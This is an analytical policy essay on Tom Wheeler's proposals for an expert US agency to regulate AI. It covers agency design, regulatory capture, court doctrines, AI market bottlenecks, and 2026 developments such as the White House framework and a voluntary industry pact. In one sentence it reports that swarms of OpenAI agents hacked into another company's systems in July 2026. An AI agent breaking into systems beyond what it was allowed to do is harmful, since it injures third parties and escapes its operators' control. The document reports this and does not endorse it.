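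Wheeler answered that existing regulators would keep some of the work. The road safety regulator would still deal with AI in cars, and the Food and Drug Administration with AI in medical implants. The digital agency would help them with its expertise and handle broader problems itself. This division is sensible, but some cases will be hard. A chatbot that gives medical advice might be a medical device, a digital service or both, and Wheeler did not explain which agency would decide.

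Rozenshtein also doubted that the government could hire the experts, since some AI engineers earned millions. Wheeler said that it had to try and should pay them properly, and he noted that a government program had sequenced the human genome. That comparison doesn't help much, because the genome project paid scientists to do research that many of them wanted to do anyway, and it did not have to outbid companies offering them millions. A better answer is that a regulator only needs enough people to test advanced models and notice when a company's claims are misleading. That takes a much smaller team than building the models, though the team would have to come from the same expensive group.

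### Would it slow innovation?

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a strong case that they will cause serious harm. Londono (2026) takes a milder position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, calling for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Both arguments concern technology regulation in general and are not replies to Wheeler.

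Wheeler conceded to Rozenshtein that tight, detailed rules discourage innovation and investment, which is why he prefers rules about effects. But he said he had tried to write such rules three times at the FCC, and executives who used to complain about rigid regulation then complained about uncertainty. He concluded that they did not want any regulation.

The objections to detailed rules and to general ones may both be right. A detailed rule can prevent a company from using a better method. A rule that only forbids harm to children leaves the method open, but companies can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator, and startups have less money to spend on lawyers. Wheeler's codes would reduce this uncertainty by spelling out what companies must do, but the more detailed the codes are, the more they resemble the old rules. He has answered the charge that he wants rigid regulation, but he has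 not estimated what his approach would cost.

### Would the companies capture it?

Rozenshtein also worried about regulatory capture. He thought Altman's license would have entrenched the largest companies in a market where the cost of computing power already favored them. Wheeler agreed that concentration in hardware mattered. He mocked big companies that claim to worry about the small rivals they are trying to destroy, but he did not explain how his own agency would avoid capture.

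Wheeler's account of how broadcasters weakened the conditions on their FCC licenses suggests that AI companies could do the same to a code of conduct, especially with their own people helping to draft it. The 2020 plan offered some protection through the public's half of the Code Council and the agency's power to overrule the council. The right of injured people to sue is probably the best safeguard, because it would still work if the agency stopped enforcing its codes.

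Wheeler once lobbied for the trade association CTIA, but at the FCC he adopted net neutrality rules that it opposed. An agency can't count on every former lobbyist to act that way.

Brookings, where Wheeler works, also takes money from technology companies. It disclosed Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors under his licensing essay, and Microsoft and IBM under the essay he wrote with Levin, and said that no donation had influenced either. In the licensing essay he rejected an idea that Microsoft's president supported, which is some evidence of his independence. In the other essay, he and Levin asked the government to reassure companies like Microsoft that they could work together, a step those companies would probably welcome.

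### What the courts would allow

Even if Congress created the agency, courts could limit what it did. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court set out the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have "clear congressional authorization" before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), Wheeler and a co-author who had also worked at the FCC called the doctrine a "shark in the water". They thought it threatened both Senate bills because nobody knew which decisions the Court would consider major.

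The two men doubted that Congress would pass a bill that spelled out every power. Both had worked on the 1996 telecommunications law, and they thought its vague wording had been necessary to win votes. To influence companies without regulating them, they suggested that federal, state and local governments buy AI only from companies that kept their voluntary safety commitments to the White House. This might work well in defense, health care and education, where governments are large customers, but it would do less for a teenager talking to a companion chatbot.

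The Washington Examiner's *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and its implications for Big Tech* reasonably argues that the doctrine allows regulation of important matters as long as Congress authorizes it clearly. A new AI statute would be much safer in court than the FCC's attempt to fit the internet into a 1934 law. But Wheeler also wants the agency to deal with unforeseen harms, which Congress can't list in advance. Monast's *Emerging Technology Governance in the Shadow of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2023) describes the same conflict between the doctrine and the flexible powers that a new technology requires.

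The *Loper Bright* ruling of 2024, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes, added to the worry. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) warned that weaker agencies would leave decisions about AI to the AI companies. The warning is overstated, because Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to require "reasonable" safety measures. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

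Wheeler's codes raise another constitutional problem because private companies would help write them. Congress tried something similar in 1933, when it let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" that became binding once the president approved them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this system in *Schechter Poultry* (1935). Congress had given the president almost no guidance on what the codes should contain, and the Court said Congress could not hand its lawmaking power to trade groups. In 1940, however, the Court upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve or change.

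Recent cases follow the same line:

- **Horse racing.** In 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write safety rules for racing, because the FTC could reject the rules but not change them. Congress then gave the FTC power to change them, and in 2024 the same court accepted that part of the law.

- **FINRA.** Also in 2024, an appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. It thought that the firm would probably win its argument that a private body could not have such power on its own.

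- **The FCC's subsidy fund.** Telephone companies pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service cheaper for rural areas, schools and others, and a private company helps to calculate the payments. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three in 2025, because Congress had given enough guidance and the FCC made the final decisions.

Wheeler's plan should survive this kind of challenge if Congress sets clear goals for the codes. His agency could edit every draft, as the FTC now can in horse racing, and it would do its own enforcement, which avoids FINRA's problem. But the agency would have to review the drafts carefully. If it approved whatever the drafting group sent, companies could argue in court that private parties were making the law. That review would take time, though Wheeler had hoped expert drafting would make the process faster.

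## Market power, frontier AI and the politics of 2025–2026

In 2023 Wheeler sorted AI's harms by how much new law each would need. By late 2025 he was writing mostly about "Big AI", his name for the companies that control the technology. At a Brookings panel that December, he said Congress had a "small window" to stop a few companies from deciding who could compete, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). He still wanted a digital agency, but its first job would now be to keep AI markets open.

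### The AI stack

Wheeler set out the new argument in February 2026 in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, which marked 30 years since the Telecommunications Act of 1996. When Congress passed that act, the main bottleneck in telephone service was the "last mile", the wire into each home, which a new phone company needed to reach customers.

Wheeler sees similar bottlenecks in the AI stack, the layers that AI depends on. Chips are at the bottom. Cloud companies fill data centers with them and rent out the computing power, which developers use to train and run models. Other businesses build applications on the models. A company that controls one layer can refuse to serve businesses in the layer above, give its own products better terms, or bundle those products with something customers already need.

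Wheeler says little about chips, although Nvidia dominates that market. On the cloud, he says that three companies control about two-thirds of capacity, a figure he gave for the US at the December panel and for the world a month later. Three large rivals can still compete with each other, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone is being shut out.

Wheeler described the bottleneck in models more fully in a January speech to European regulators, *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026). An application sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Once developers have built a product around one company's API, switching to another model is expensive and risky. He also described data as a bottleneck.

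Wheeler worries most about the top layer, because the companies that own models are moving into applications. Google, for example, has put its Gemini model into Gmail and Docs. A startup that sold an email assistant built on Gemini would compete with its own supplier.

His remedy has two steps. First, ex ante rules would require companies to offer computing power and models to everyone on fair, non-discriminatory terms, and to let customers move to a competitor. These rules would have exceptions for safety and national security. Safety evaluations, audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement would follow ex post.

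The first step revives the 2020 plan's duty to deal, which was not among the four obligations he proposed for AI in 2023. The order of the steps is also new. In 2023 he wanted rules about what AI products do to people. He now writes that regulating what models do "matters but is not the essential governance problem".

### Does access have to come first?

Wheeler claims that the second step is "impossible without step one", because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But the first step gives customers and competitors access, and auditors need a different kind. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can enter a drug factory even though the company keeps its methods secret from other manufacturers. Congress could give AI inspectors the same right without making companies share their models with competitors.

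Wheeler's plan opens the market first and turns to enforcement second, but enforcement has already started without that first step. He repeats Lina Khan's point that existing laws cover AI, and the FTC has demanded safety documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Part of the second step may have to come first. Wheeler would let companies withhold access for safety reasons, but someone has to test a model to know whether those reasons are real. Without that testing, a company could call any inconvenient customer a security risk.

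Open markets would still help with accountability. A hospital that can easily change its AI supplier has more influence over it, and researchers can find faults more easily in models they can use freely. These are good reasons to take both steps together.

### Are models becoming commodities?

Wheeler wrote in February that AI models were starting to become commodities, which customers buy mainly on price because every seller's version is much the same. He said shrinking profits would push the companies that own the models into applications. He compared these companies to AT&T, which moved into local phone service when competition drove down the price of long-distance calls.

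His own figures from the month before, however, suggest that closed models are not a commodity. He told the European regulators that these models, which customers can use only on the owner's terms, took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Open models were cheaper and often performed about as well. On those figures, closed models earned roughly six times as much revenue for the same amount of use, which is more extra than customers normally pay for a commodity.

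Wheeler attributes the difference to lock-in, which would justify rules that make switching easier. But many customers may simply be paying for the best model, since even a lead of a few months can matter to a programmer. If so, easier switching would change less than he expects. A digital agency would need to find out which explanation is right before it wrote a rule, perhaps by checking how often customers switch when a better model appears.

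### What the 1996 act achieved

Wheeler calls the 1996 act "prescient" because Congress focused on market structure and did not try to predict the technology. It gave the FCC the job of finding and opening bottlenecks, and the commission took more than 100 actions, including rulemakings, to do so.

He also admits that "scale won". Much of the old AT&T came back together through mergers, and a couple of national companies bought up local cable operators. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance.

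The act's central experiment is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests. The act required local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers, at prices based on a method the FCC chose. The phone companies sued. The Supreme Court rejected part of the FCC's approach in 1999 but upheld its pricing method in 2002, and in 2004 an appeals court threw out much of what remained. By then many newcomers had gone bankrupt. Most of the lasting competition came from cable and mobile companies, which had their own networks.

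Free-market economists, including some at the American Enterprise Institute, argued at the time that forced sharing at low prices discouraged both incumbents and their competitors from building networks. The same objection applies to AI, since a cloud company may build fewer data centers if competitors can use them on the same terms. When chips are scarce, someone also has to decide who gets them.

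Adam Thierer and other defenders of permissionless innovation prefer a different part of the 1996 act, Section 230, and credit its protection from lawsuits for the success of American internet companies. Wheeler attributes the early internet's success to open networks and standards, which let Google and Facebook reach users without anyone's permission. Both probably helped, but Section 230 did nothing to stop those companies from later closing their own platforms to competitors.

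The officials who carried out the act are closer to Wheeler. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, calls for an AI law of similar scope and an expert agency for the companies to work with. He thinks Congress will almost certainly pass some AI law, probably after the 2026 elections. Blair Levin, his chief of staff at the FCC, also worries that the government lacks expertise. In Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026), he calls the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and says this is deliberate.

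### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress protect children, promote innovation and keep the United States in the lead. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, responded in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that the framework listed AI's effects but ignored the companies whose decisions had caused them.

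They proposed four principles instead. Accountability means that companies answer for the consequences of their decisions. Access means that others can use models and computing power on fair terms. Agency means the power to decide how AI develops, which they do not want to leave to a few chief executives. Action means binding rules, enforced by an expert federal agency. The principles explain the two men's priorities well but omit most of what a legislator would need, such as which companies the regulator would cover.

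It is reasonable for the framework to send recommendations to Congress, because a president cannot create an agency or a new legal duty alone, and Wheeler also wants Congress to act. The goal of protecting children also fits his 2023 argument that AI rules should address effects. His better objection is that a goal does little until someone has the power to enforce it.

Wheeler and Baer have written a book, *Power & Peril: Big Tech, Big AI, and the Fight for the Digital Future*, which was forthcoming from the Brookings Institution's press in March 2026. That September, their *Too little, too late* argued that antitrust cases still move too slowly for technology markets. The 2020 paper made the same argument, but it carries more weight coming from Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement.

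In November, Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those that followed the railroad booms could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals. Antitrust law is better prepared for this problem than for most, because the government reviews large mergers before they happen. But the government can allow a merger it would otherwise oppose if the smaller company is about to fail and has no other serious buyer. Many AI companies might meet those conditions in a crash.

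### An offer at the G7

In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies joined the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, at their summit in France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to set common AI standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the standards are binding. The standards would cover how companies treat competitors and customers as well as technical matters. The proposal closely resembles Wheeler's codes of conduct, applied to several countries.

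One precedent in the essay is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes it harder for their banks to do business abroad. The other is the Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. The essay says the committee was created after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The committee issued a stricter set of standards, Basel III, after the crisis.

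These precedents show how an international standard can become binding, but not how to write one with industry, because both bodies consist mainly of public officials. Their standards also depend on national enforcement. When US regulators proposed the last part of Basel III in 2023, banks fought it so hard that a year later the regulators said they would cut the planned increase in capital requirements by about half. The United States already has bank regulators to enforce the Basel standards, but it would first have to decide who should enforce an AI standard.

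Wheeler had praised a similar arrangement in his January speech in Brussels. European countries agreed on common guidance for net neutrality, and each country's regulator then enforced it. He said compatible rules mattered more than identical ones.

### The "morally binding" pact

Public alarm about AI grew that summer. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, recalls that in July swarms of AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. On September 29 President Trump signed an AI safety agreement with technology executives at the White House. Singh (2026), in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, reports that he described it as "almost like a Constitution".

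The agreement has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies are to maintain "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure their AI systems do not hack others "in unintended ways". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) adds that they are to work with outside auditors and that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

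The six signatories were Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, were not among them.

Wheeler had published *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* earlier that month. In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the agreement let the companies decide the scope of their own oversight. Khan was harsher, telling ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure".

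The agreement may have slightly more legal force than its critics suggest. The FTC can sue a company that deceives the public by breaking a promise, as it did when Facebook broke its privacy promises. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" when nobody has defined the word. A code of conduct would define it, for instance by naming the tests a model has to pass before release.

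The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide sales for breaking its AI law. Euronews contrasts the EU with the US in the title of its article *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Wheeler would probably agree, since McCarthy's interview *I think we have a lot to learn from the EU* (2026) quotes him in its title.

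### Does Wheeler now worry about losing control of AI?

In 2023, Wheeler did not want talk of "dystopian" outcomes to distract from the AI systems already in use. He and Baer took much the same position in March 2026, calling the concentration of decisions in a few hands a "more immediate and tangible risk" than machines escaping human control.

Wheeler has since given existential risk more attention. In September, the same month as his essay on AI safety, he joined his colleague William Galston on a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*. But he tends to treat even extreme danger as a question of who decides. He had said in Brussels that a handful of people were making choices with "potentially existential consequences" beyond public oversight. In that remark he took the danger more seriously than he had in 2023, but he did not put it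 ahead of his concern about private power.

Market power and loss of control over AI need partly different solutions. Public oversight would help with both, but a more competitive market might make a loss of control more likely, because each company would have less time to test a model before a competitor released one. In his two-step plan, Wheeler puts competition first and does not explain how the agency should choose when the two goals conflict.

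### Government review of new models

The Trump administration has also gone beyond voluntary promises. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a license. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

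This system is much faster than Wheeler's agency would be. It can stop a dangerous model before release, whereas his agency would first need a code. The government held back two leading models for almost three weeks, which weakens his 2023 comparison of slowing AI to stopping the sunrise.

Wheeler's agency would be better at telling companies in advance what they have to do. A company can do little to plan for an unexpected export order. Hundt warned on July 1 that "ad hoc decisions by government" threatened the companies' investments, and he thought they would therefore benefit from a law. Congress could combine the two approaches by giving the digital agency a narrow emergency power to delay a model, with a time limit and quick review by a judge. Wheeler has not proposed this, and it would bring him closer to the licensing he rejected in 2024.

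### Can the agency be independent?

Wheeler wants an agency that is independent of the president. In an interview with the Shorenstein Center (2025), he said his old agency, the FCC, had lost that independence and was now offering broadcasters help with their business plans in return for help with the administration's political aims.

His main example was the FCC's treatment of the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. In September 2025 the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to a Kimmel monologue and said the FCC could act "the easy way or the hard way". Wheeler took this as a threat to the licenses of local stations that carried ABC, Kimmel's network. Wheeler also said that Carr would not take up an $8 billion merger involving CBS's parent company until CBS settled a lawsuit that Trump had brought against it. Carr has denied that the merger review and the lawsuit were connected.

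Wheeler pointed out that a company can appeal a formal FCC decision but not a hint from the FCC's chairman. The courts still have some power to intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. But a company that needs the FCC's approval for a merger has a strong reason not to sue.

Wheeler's FCC faced a milder version of this complaint, over an open policy recommendation rather than a threat about a comedian's jokes. President Obama publicly urged the agency in November 2014 to adopt strong net neutrality rules, and it did so three months later. Republicans accused the White House of improper influence.

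In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review. Wheeler said this required the White House to approve everything the agencies consider. That description is somewhat too broad, but he was right that the order broke with 90 years of practice at the FCC.

The Supreme Court then removed a stronger protection. Since 1935, the Court had let Congress bar presidents from firing members of some commissions without good cause. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. By July 2026, the Court had ruled against her. According to Hundt, a president can now remove any member of such a commission.

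The ruling badly weakens the 2020 plan's guarantee that one of the three commissioners would come from outside the majority party. A president could fire that commissioner and leave the seat empty. Hundt regrets the loss of bipartisanship more than the loss of independence. As chairman he tried to get unanimous votes, partly because dissent made it easier for companies to overturn a decision in court. A chairman who doesn't have to win over the other party has less reason to compromise.

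Wheeler's preference for rules that change quickly makes the problem worse. If an agency can rewrite its codes every year, a president who controls it can too. That president might demand that the agency investigate an AI company whose chatbot criticized him, or stop enforcing a code against a company that supported him.

Wheeler's opposition to licensing looks wiser after Carr's threat, which depended on the stations' need for licenses. A digital agency that issued no licenses would have less to threaten companies with, though it could still investigate and fine them. Congress could limit the danger further by writing the main duties into the statute and requiring the agency to publish its contacts with the White House. It could also keep the 2020 plan's right for injured people to sue, since the president cannot fire the judges who would hear their cases. Each of these limits would reduce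 the flexibility Wheeler wants the agency to have.

His essays of February and March 2026, written before the ruling, call for an expert agency without explaining how to protect it from a president. Others are working on the agency's design. That February, George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a summit on a new digital regulator. According to the institute's event page, *Designing a New Digital Regulator*, more than 20 works propose or analyze such an agency. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists research questions drawn from the discussions. Research on those questions now has to assume that the president can fire the agency's leaders.
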